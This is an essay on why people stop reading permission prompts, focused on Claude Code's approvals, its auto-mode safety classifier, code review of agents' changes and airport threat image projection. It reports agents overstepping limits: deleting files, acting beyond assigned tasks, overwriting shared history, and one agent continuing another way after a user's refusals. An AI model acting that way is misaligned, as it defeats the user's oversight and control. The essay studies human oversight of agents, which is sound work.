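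Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, originally stopped by default for the user's approval before every shell command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user could also choose "don't ask again", write rules that approved certain commands in advance, or switch to a mode that skipped all prompts. For larger tasks, the agent could first present a plan for the user to accept or reject.

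According to Anthropic, the prompts required dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

### What users do with the prompts

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts dates from August 2026. Anthropic gave a figure of 93% in its earlier post on how it built auto mode, and it doesn't explain the difference. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

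Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't just approve whatever the agent presents. Plans are probably rarer than commands, and they arrive when users expect them. They also contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, lists plans and previews of changed text as the most informative things an agent can ask a user to approve. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

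Users may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach or remember something they forgot to mention. Nobody has counted how many accepted plans users should have rejected, so the 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they review them well.

Experienced users seem to want questions at this level. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper about adjusting how much a coding agent does on its own, reports a survey of 21 such users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code.

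By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had reduced the number of prompts themselves, either by bypassing permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines two very different choices. Telling the agent not to ask again before running the project's tests is a sensible standing decision, similar to letting Chrome remember a decision about a faulty certificate. But users who bypass every prompt have stopped reviewing commands at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt bypassed.

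Standing approvals can also cover more than they seem to. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any command that runs a program written in the programming language Python. Such a program can do almost anything on the machine, so Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to approving every command.

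*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. People only file such reports when something breaks, so the numbers can't show how often skipping the prompts does no harm.

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than the approval rate might suggest. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said he stopped caring after a while because the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

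More than three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they are paying attention where it is worthwhile under the reading rule. But these are volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people are more likely to overstate how careful they are than to understate it.

After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Agents are meant to look for alternatives after a refusal, but users who see that refusing changes so little have less reason to consider the next request, just as visitors have little reason to refuse cookies on a site that tracks them anyway.

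### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, 13.6% of the 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Repetition within the session explains the smaller part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the commands early on and about 95% after 50 or more prompts, a rise of 12 points. If they had stayed as attentive as they were early on, they would have missed 83% of all the commands instead of 86%.

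For every 17 testers who caught the command early in a session, about five caught it later, a relative drop of 70%. A designer who gets users to read carefully at first could therefore still lose most of that attention to repetition.

Repetition may already have affected the early figure. "Early" doesn't mean the very first prompt, and professional testers have presumably dismissed thousands of windows in other programs, which may have trained them the way licence agreements seem to have trained web users. The test has no group without such experience.

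The decline is also less certain than the low starting level. Anthropic doesn't say that it timed the dangerous command at random. If it planted the command after a fixed time, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would mostly be those who approved fastest, and they might have missed it even early on. The post also doesn't give the number of testers in each group. If 100 testers saw the command after 50 or more prompts, 5% would mean five refusals, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

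### Why most testers missed the command early on

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so L in the reading rule was close to zero. When Busse and colleagues put up to 50 cents at stake, the rate of wrong choices fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. An effect of that size would still leave about 70% of testers missing an early command. But the effect could be larger for a developer whose company's database is at risk, because that developer has much more than 50 cents to lose.

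Some commands are also hard to judge even for someone who reads them. In 31 of the reports of damaged files, the prompt didn't include the information the user needed. One example is a routine-looking request to run a setup script. The prompt shows the script's name but not the instructions inside it, so reading the prompt is very unlikely to reveal the problem. This explains the testers' failure less well, because Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, but it may matter more in ordinary use.

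People did much better in an experiment that described every action in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks it had been given. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse each action, and they refused 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks.

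They didn't achieve this by refusing everything, since they approved 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required. They also decided quickly, taking 142 seconds on average for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. One debatable case lowered the result. The assistant offered to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people let it. In the other six cases, they refused 68% of the time.

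The table compares these results with those of the students who installed apps for three weeks while the warning kept the same look.

| | Students installing apps | People supervising a simulated day | Testers of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate at first | 87% | 60% (whole session) | About 17% |
| Catch rate later | 55% after three weeks | Not measured | About 5% after 50 or more prompts |
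| Share of requests that were bad | 37% | 39% | One request per session |
| What people had to recognise | Four permissions they had learned in advance | Actions outside the assigned tasks, in plain words | A dangerous shell command |

Repetition caused most of the students' missed warnings, but only because they missed so few at first. The coding testers had no list of things to look for, and nearly all their prompts were harmless. The three experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of the gap each difference explains. Still, the comparison suggests that people keep reading when bad requests are frequent and the wording is plain, and a household assistant can control only the wording.

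### From prompts to automated review

Anthropic concluded that software should review most commands. Auto mode began as a research preview and became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it. Anthropic scheduled the extension to most Claude apps for the last week of October, bringing the change to people who have never written code.

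Claude Code's auto mode allows harmless steps, such as reading files, and changes inside the project folder, which the user can usually undo. A classifier checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanation, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

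In the test with planted commands, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and its catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier would have allowed, or 5%, so having a tester check everything as well would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The classifier did a little worse on real cases. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

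In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a set of proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a household assistant might read "help my brother out this month" as permission to lend him two thousand pounds. Such mistakes matter for check-ins because a classifier can detect that the transfer is large, but only the account holder knows whether she meant to allow it.

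Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because users chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database may have preferred to approve each step, so manual sessions could contain more serious accidents even if the approvals prevented some.

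On his blog, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. His request is reasonable because the company benefits if agents can work for hours without interruption.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A catch rate of 13.6% casts doubt on that advice, but a person who has decided to supervise one risky change is in a different situation from a tester who has just clicked through fifty harmless prompts.

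### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

A user can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published half a year before the change of default, reports that experienced users more often let Claude Code approve all its own actions. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

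Interruptions became more common too. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. If so, people who manually approve fewer actions may still be supervising the agent.

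The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more critical, noting that in more than 90% of cases even experienced users don't intervene. But a low interruption rate, like a high approval rate, could mean either that users aren't paying attention or that the agent seldom needs correcting.

Users interrupted agents for many reasons other than catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or a correction, which may include mistakes the user caught. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

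Some of the increase may also come from interruptions that replace refusals, since a user who approves each command can stop an unwanted one by pressing "no", while a user who has switched to automatic approval has to interrupt. Anthropic mentions two other explanations, that experienced users take on harder tasks and that the default settings push beginners towards manual approval.

The comparison may not even show how individuals change. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent and interrupted it freely from the start, while casual users never reached that many sessions.

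Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. A question about which approach to take is much more like a check-in than a permission prompt is, because the agent lacks information that the user has. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study doesn't measure how carefully people answered.

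Anthropic uses these results to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action. It would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. That is reasonable for software, where a developer can test the result and usually undo a mistake, but it works less well when an action takes effect at once. The account holder can interrupt an assistant that is still comparing insurance policies, but her brother will already have the money by the time she notices the transfer to him.

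### Reviewing the code an agent has written

Developers have another chance to catch an agent's mistakes when they read its code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and compared how they review code with how they approve actions. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% still often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. That may be sensible for a harmless type of action, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code that developers later review.

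Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. The survey can't establish why, but perhaps the people who use agents most also hear about more incidents.

People may also come to check the code itself less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews submitted over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten sets of changes written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers could approve the changes, ask for improvements or only comment. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

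| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for improvements | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the first tenth with the last makes the change look as large as possible. Approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Individual approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%.

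Yu and colleagues favour a combination of habituation and growing workload as the explanation. The main alternative is justified trust. All four of the agents they analysed separately were updated during 2025, and if the code got better, reviewers should have approved more of it. The researchers had no measure of code quality.

Their argument against justified trust relies on the 22% drop in comments. They reason that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. Under the reading rule, however, a sensible reviewer reads less closely when mistakes become rarer, because p falls and close reading is less useful. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. Better code would both raise approvals and reduce comments.

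The researchers also found that reviewers who became more approving tended to write fewer comments. This doesn't help separate the explanations, since people who find fewer faults will approve more and comment less.

Approval seemed to depend on a reviewer's experience rather than the date, which is stronger evidence for habituation. If better agents were the only cause, approval should have risen over the months even among people new to reviewing agents' code. But each reviewer gains experience as the months pass, and half of them contributed 17 reviews or fewer, which is hardly enough to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Reviewers who also assign the agent's tasks may have learned to give it clearer instructions, so approval could have risen with experience because the code improved, even if they reviewed it as carefully as before.

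In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of human changes and 30.7% of agents' changes in the same projects. By June, the approval rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. This fits growing trust in agents at least as well as it fits habituation. Habituation should spread to similar stimuli, and code from people and code from agents reach reviewers in much the same form, so habituated reviewers should have approved more of both.

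The results for individual agents are also inconclusive. Approval of code from GitHub Copilot rose by 9.1 points from the earlier half to the later half. The changes for the other three agents were smaller and could all be due to chance.

The typical time between the submission of a change and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That includes the time the code waited for someone to open it, so it doesn't show that people read more slowly or more carefully. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog. If they are right, overload may explain part of the decline in comments, and a reviewer with fewer changes to read might return to her earlier standards immediately.

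Records of faults found after approval would help to decide between these explanations. If changes approved late in the period failed no more often than those approved early, the reviewers had good reason to approve more. If approved changes failed more often while the overall quality of the agents' work stayed the same, the reviewers had become less attentive.

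## Planted tests and answers given in advance

Airport security officers do much the same job as someone who approves an agent's commands. They inspect thousands of X-ray images, almost none of which show a weapon. Airports can measure how often officers miss one by inserting images of fictional weapons, and they immediately tell the officer whether she found them. An assistant could test its user with false requests in the same way. It could also ask for the user's own answer before showing what it would do. Both designs give the reviewer some work even when nothing is wrong.

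### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), observers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one and about 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). People who search image after image still find nearly all the targets when targets are common, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies in which even trained radiologists and airport officers showed it.

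A person can miss a target because she can't tell it from harmless objects, or because she demands more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two causes. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to recognise targets didn't clearly change. The smaller studies found the largest shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

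Some of this shift is sensible. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of her errors low should report a target only if the evidence is at least k times as likely with a target as without one, where

k = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless report)/(cost of a miss)

and p is the share of cases that contain a target. If both errors cost the same, k is 1 when half the images contain a target and 99 when one in 100 does. For the household's account holder, one request in 500 hides a mistake. Suppose that a needless refusal costs her a minute and a missed mistake two hours. Then k is about 4, so she should refuse on fairly weak evidence. If she adjusted only to how rare mistakes are, her threshold would be 499, or 120 times too strict.

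The reading rule is about whether to look at a prompt, while this one is about what to do after looking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also examine fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. In some experiments, people got so used to answering "no target" that they answered too soon, the same kind of habit as the account holder's automatic "yes".

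Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined put targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. The shift grew steadily as targets became rarer, so one mistake in 500 prompts (0.2%) is probably worse for attention than the conditions in most of these experiments.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports use a countermeasure called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. The officer has to find the item without knowing that it is fictional, and the system then shows whether she did. At many airports, officers who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, officers found 88% of the planted items.

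Planted items measure attention, but they might also help people find real targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for a T among slightly distorted Ls, and in later experiments also for an O among Qs. Each student did one part of the experiment with only ordinary images and another with 50 planted targets mixed in. The researchers counted only the targets that weren't planted.

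| Share of ordinary targets found | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3, both letters | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Experiment 4, letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Experiment 4, letter planted seldom | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The planted targets in experiment 3 raised the share of images with something to find from 20% to 40%, but prevented only about a quarter of the misses. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. In experiment 2, students became no better at finding a letter that was never planted.

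Eye tracking in experiment 3 suggests why the benefit was so narrow. Students looked at about 17 of the 24 letters in an image with no target, whether or not the researchers had planted targets in other images. But they looked first at letters that resembled the one planted most often. So they seem to have learned where to look from the planted targets, without searching more thoroughly. Similarly, an account holder tested with forged invoices might learn to recognise those but still miss a bad exclusion in an insurance policy.

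Feedback probably matters less than the planted targets themselves. In experiment 4, planted targets helped even when nobody told the students whether they had found them. Students who got feedback found more targets overall, 75.1% against 68.0%. But they may have been better searchers to begin with, because their lead was not clearly larger in the part with planted targets than in the part without, where nobody got feedback.

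Feedback on ordinary images may even make people less alert. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they were right, presumably because nearly every message confirmed there had been nothing to find. An assistant that reports "All went well" after each payment might have the same effect on the account holder.

Other attempts to counter the prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but these also made people report more targets that weren't there. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in such false reports, but their students made so few that a small change would have been hard to detect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that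 in simulated breast screening, planted cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

### Evidence from working airports

Becker and colleagues cite research in which officers detected more threats at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at those that hadn't. This is encouraging, although the airports may also have differed in training or equipment. American results could help, but they are classified. In 2016 GAO, the US government's audit office, recommended that airports send complete results to the national database.

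The longest of these studies, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), followed 41 officers at an international airport for 18 weeks. One group screened bags for up to an hour at a time, and the other kept to the usual 20 minutes. About one image in 46 contained a planted item. Over the study, the share of planted items that officers found rose in the group with longer sessions and didn't clearly change in the other.

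So officers didn't gradually stop noticing the planted items, at least over four months. But they had about three years' experience on average, and any decline may have happened before the study began. All of them saw planted items, so the study can't show whether officers who never saw planted items would have found fewer weapons.

Planted items also didn't prevent lapses under pressure. In the group with long sessions, officers who had to inspect images quickly found fewer planted items as a session went on. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study at another airport, where the detection rate of officers who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour. That looks more like overload than habituation, and more tests would add to the load.

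### What planted requests would cost a household

If planted requests worked, they would make the account holder pay more attention to prompts that mostly aren't worth reading. By the reading rule, she would still spend nearly three times as much time reading as she saved, because missing a planted request does her no harm. Planted requests make sense only for prompts where real mistakes are expensive or fairly common, such as large transfers to new recipients.

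The false requests would also have to be frequent. Becker's ratio of one planted target to three ordinary images would mean two false requests a day. At the airport's rate she would see about 48 a year, which is less of a nuisance, but the assistant would learn little from them. If she caught 70% of them, her true catch rate could be between about 57% and 83%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling many results before judging an officer, and using a large collection of items that represent the real threats.

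Even airports struggle to make convincing fakes. Officers rated 34% of planted images as having a visible flaw or showing an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) then measured how much such flaws help officers find the items. Items that were badly aligned with the rest of the bag were easier to find, but the overall effect of the flaws was small. Without them, officers would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%.

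A household assistant would face a harder version of this problem. Its user knows her own bills, so she would suspect an invoice from a plumber she never called but could miss a subtle mistake in a real one. She might also get so used to tests that she mistakes a real fraud for a test. She would still refuse the payment, but she might not warn her bank.

Some people will resent being tested. According to Becker and colleagues, airport officers said that planted images made their work more engaging, but checking bags is their job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break or retraining, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff. At home there is no employer, but the assistant would still be deceiving its user for a few seconds. The user should at least agree to the tests beforehand,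 as officers do when they take the job.

The assistant must also never carry out a planted request. Airports have an equivalent problem, because the image of a fictional weapon might hide a real one, so they rescreen every bag shown with a fictional weapon. Even with this safeguard, planted tests work only for requests with a known right answer, which excludes most of the questions that check-ins are for. Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation doesn't have this limitation.

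### Making people think before they accept advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 participants, who had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice together with an explanation. But they liked these designs least, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy thinking hard.

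Having people decide before they see the AI's decision may work better than making them wait before they answer. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence of anchoring, in which people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own view. A delay doesn't ensure that people use the time to think, and in the experiments on rare targets, a delay before people could answer did not eliminate the prevalence effect.

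Language models and agents often produce a plan and a long draft instead of a single piece of advice, so there is more to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Each participant reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated. The error was a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps.

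Participants first judged whether the plan and draft were ready to use. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of four groups, which determined what happened next:

- One group picked a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words.
- Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third did both exercises in that order.
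- The control group clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then judged the draft again and wrote feedback on it, with a possible bonus for good feedback.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two questions brought no clear added benefit and may have made things worse. Yet participants found the "what if" question more helpful. This, along with the dislike that Buçinca and colleagues observed, suggests that designers shouldn't choose a forcing question by asking users which they prefer.

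The two studies differ on who benefits. Buçinca and colleagues found the largest gains among people who enjoy thinking. In Ghosh's experiment, people's thinking style and experience with AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgement, but overreliance depended mainly on the question they were asked. If Ghosh's result holds, a well-chosen question could reduce overreliance even among people who don't enjoy thinking.

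Neither experiment shows what happens after weeks of use. Ghosh's participants answered the questions for five tasks in about an hour, and 60% of the plans they saw contained an error. Those conditions encourage checking, because someone who has just found a mistake has a reason to look for another. After a hundred faultless plans, she might choose the first assumption on the list without reading it, as some doctors may do when an alert requires a reason for an override. The forcing questions had no right or wrong answers, so they would not prevent this.

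Requiring people to type out the key text of a warning stayed more effective under repetition, though only within a five-minute test. People in that test had to copy the right words to continue, but there is no such check when they can choose any reason they like.

### Three offers instead of one

Suppose the household's insurance is due for renewal and the assistant has found three offers. The excess is the part of each claim the account holder would pay herself.

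| | Yearly price | Excess | Bicycles stolen away from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | £390 | £150 | Covered |
| Offer B | £310 | £300 | Not covered |
| Offer C | £430 | £300 | Not covered |

The assistant picks B because it is the cheapest. If it asks "Approve offer B?", the account holder sees a reasonable price from a reputable insurer and taps "yes". The question doesn't remind her that her son leaves his bicycle at the station every day.

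If the assistant instead asks "Which of these three offers would you take, and why?", she can't answer with her usual tap. She compares the rows, picks A and writes "bike at the station". The assistant then tells her that it would have chosen B, which costs £80 less. She can still change her mind, but now she knows she would be giving up the bike at the station to save £80. The assistant has also learned why she prefers A, which it can use next year.

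Research on rare targets gives some reason to expect the second question to work better. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target. This suggests that the assistant shouldn't follow its open question with a routine "Approve?", although choosing an insurance policy is very different from searching for a letter.

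The answers can also show whether she is reading. Offer C costs more than B and is no better, so nobody who compares the offers has a reason to take it. If the assistant shuffles the order and she picks at random whenever she doesn't read, she will choose such an offer in a third of those cases. The share of questions she reads is then

1 − 3c

where c is how often she picks the pointless offer. If she did so four times in 30 questions, she would have read about 60% of them. With so few answers, though, the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to nine tenths. The method also fails if she always takes the cheapest offer without looking at the rest, because she will then never pick the pointless one.

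The assistant can run this kind of test without inventing a mistake or knowing which of the good offers she prefers. But the test needs a bad offer, and including one on purpose wastes some of her time and may make B look like a better deal than it would next to A alone.

Answering the open question might take her a minute longer than tapping "yes". At six questions a day, that would add up to about 36 hours a year. For a routine bill with a 1-in-500 chance of a two-hour mistake, even a question that exposed every mistake would save only 14 seconds on average. For the insurance renewal, there may be a one-in-five chance that she has a preference the assistant doesn't know about. If acting on that preference is worth 20 minutes of her time, the extra minute saves her four minutes on average.

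A shorter version would use the finding about assumptions. The assistant could ask, "Offer B assumes that nobody needs cover for a bicycle away from home. Is that right?" This question takes a few seconds to answer and points to the problem. But Ghosh's participants had to identify the assumption themselves, and a question that can be answered with "yes" makes it easy to approve out of habit. The assistant would also have to realise that bicycles matter, which it failed to do when it chose B.

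Even with the open question, the assistant decides which offers she sees. If it chose the three from a list of 40 by price alone, she may never have seen a better policy. She could reject all three if the assistant gave her that option, but she would need to know enough about insurance to suspect that something was missing.

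## What the cases share and which prompt designs lasted

Akhawe and Felt recorded 16.7 million Chrome certificate warnings on 4.5 million browsers over 34 days in 2013, or 3.7 for each browser that showed any. At that rate, a user might have taken two and a half years to see a hundred warnings. A developer using a coding agent could answer that many permission prompts in a day. The cases also differ in how often a prompt is pointless, what people lose by refusing, and whether they ever find out that they were wrong.

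| Case | Prompts per day | Share of false alarms | Cost of refusing | Feedback after a mistake | Ease of switching off | Longest period measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser warnings | About 0.1 | Almost none (malware) to probably most (certificates) | The page stays closed | Rare | One site at a time | More than a year |
| Medication alerts | 11 or more | About 90% in one study | The patient may go without a drug | Late, if any | The hospital decides | Five years |
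| Cookie banners | Unknown | No agreed right answer | Often extra clicks | Almost none | No binding setting in the EU | Three weeks per person |
| Agents' permission prompts | Dozens or hundreds | Probably most | The agent stops or tries another way | Quick for lost files, slow for leaked data | A click or a setting | One session |
| Airport X-ray images | Hundreds | About 98% without a planted item | A second look at the bag | Immediate for planted items | Impossible | 18 weeks |

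The number of medication alerts comes from Ancker's study, where the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year. The share of false alarms comes from the study of interaction alerts for older patients. An X-ray image isn't strictly a prompt, but an officer has to decide about each one, and nearly all show nothing dangerous.

### What wears attention down

False alarms are common in almost every case where anyone has been able to count them. Malware warnings are the exception. Chrome browsers that showed any malware warnings in those 34 days showed 2.8 on average, compared with 3.7 for certificate warnings, yet users dismissed the certificate warnings three times as often. The difference in frequency is too small to explain that gap, but the difference in reliability can. The comparison is imperfect because the two warnings also had different designs, and some people probably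 dismissed the same certificate warning every day.

In most cases the important prompt also looks like the pointless ones. A coding agent uses the same format to ask permission to run a test and to delete a folder. In a hospital without severity tiers, the alert for a trivial drug interaction looks the same as the alert for a deadly one. In the three-week experiment with app permissions, about two thirds of the decline in the catch rate depended on the warning looking the same every time.

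Refusing usually delays something the person wants to do. Someone who gets a certificate warning on a tax website on the evening of the deadline still wants to pay her tax. This must happen fairly often. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) found that governments ran 65% of the most-visited websites that triggered certificate warnings in Chrome. They worry that people learn to click through warnings on the sites where an attack would do the most damage.

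Refusing causes immediate and certain trouble, whereas a wrong approval may do no harm, or none until months later. So a person can read a prompt carefully, have doubts and approve it anyway. The reading rule doesn't account for this because the only burden it includes is the time spent reading. If the account holder refuses an insurance renewal, she may have to find another insurer that evening. An assistant could make refusing easier by returning with another offer instead of leaving the search to her.

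Finally, people seldom learn that they approved something they should have refused. A website visitor who accepts tracking sees no difference afterwards, and a doctor may never hear that an overridden alert was right. The results of careless approvals look the same to them as the results of careful ones, so experience does little to correct the habit.

### Where attention held up

Airport officers are the clearest evidence that people don't inevitably stop looking. Over 18 weeks, they got no worse at finding planted items, even though almost all the images they inspected were harmless. But inspecting images is their job, and officers who miss a planted item find out at once and may have to retrain. A household assistant can't reproduce most of these conditions, and few people would want it to.

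Some browser warnings also kept working. Users heeded about 62% of Chrome's certificate warnings after the redesign of August 2014. After Chrome began to remember decisions for a week in September 2015, Weinberger and Felt counted 9.3 million more warnings, of which users heeded 71.8%. In 2018, Reeder and colleagues still credited better designs with higher adherence. These figures show that people in general didn't start ignoring the warning once it was familiar, but not whether any individual remained attentive, because they describe all users together.

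The gene-based painkiller alerts, which were also rare for any one person, kept their acceptance rate for five years. But the cases can't separate the effect of rarity from that of usefulness, because the painkiller alerts were also more specific than most hospital alerts.

Clinicians are right to ignore a prompt more often than the other groups, although this varies a lot by type of alert. A doctor may know that her patient has taken both drugs for years, which the software may not take into account. Browser users usually can't examine a certificate better than the browser can. An override is therefore better evidence of judgement when the person has information that the software doesn't. The loan to the brother is one such case, because the account holder knows him and the assistant may have only his bank details.

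The approval rates are hard to compare because some people can switch prompts off more easily than others. Clinicians have to keep answering alerts they find useless, which pushes up the override rate. Users of Claude Code can write a rule that approves prompts they find useless in advance. Anthropic reports that the share of users with a rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks in June 2026. The 97% approval rate therefore excludes many of the prompts that users found most tiresome.

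### Designs ranked by their evidence

The designs below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that each one still helps people decide after they have seen many prompts, starting with the strongest. A small experiment that counted correct decisions can therefore rank above a huge one that only counted compliance, meaning how often people did what the prompt recommended.

| Design | What researchers measured | Longest test | Main cost |
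|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Correct judgement in laboratories, compliance in browsers | One session for judgement, about a month for compliance | Engineering work, and some useful prompts may disappear |
| Changing looks | Attention and correct judgement | Three weeks | A steady supply of new forms |
| Forced responses | Attention and correct judgement | One session | Three or four seconds per swipe, more for typing |
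| Remembered decisions | Compliance and changes of mind | Four months | Old approvals stay in force |
| Tiers of severity | Compliance | One year | Someone has to rank the risks correctly |
| Planted tests | Correct judgement | One session with a comparison, 18 weeks without | Extra prompts and some deception |
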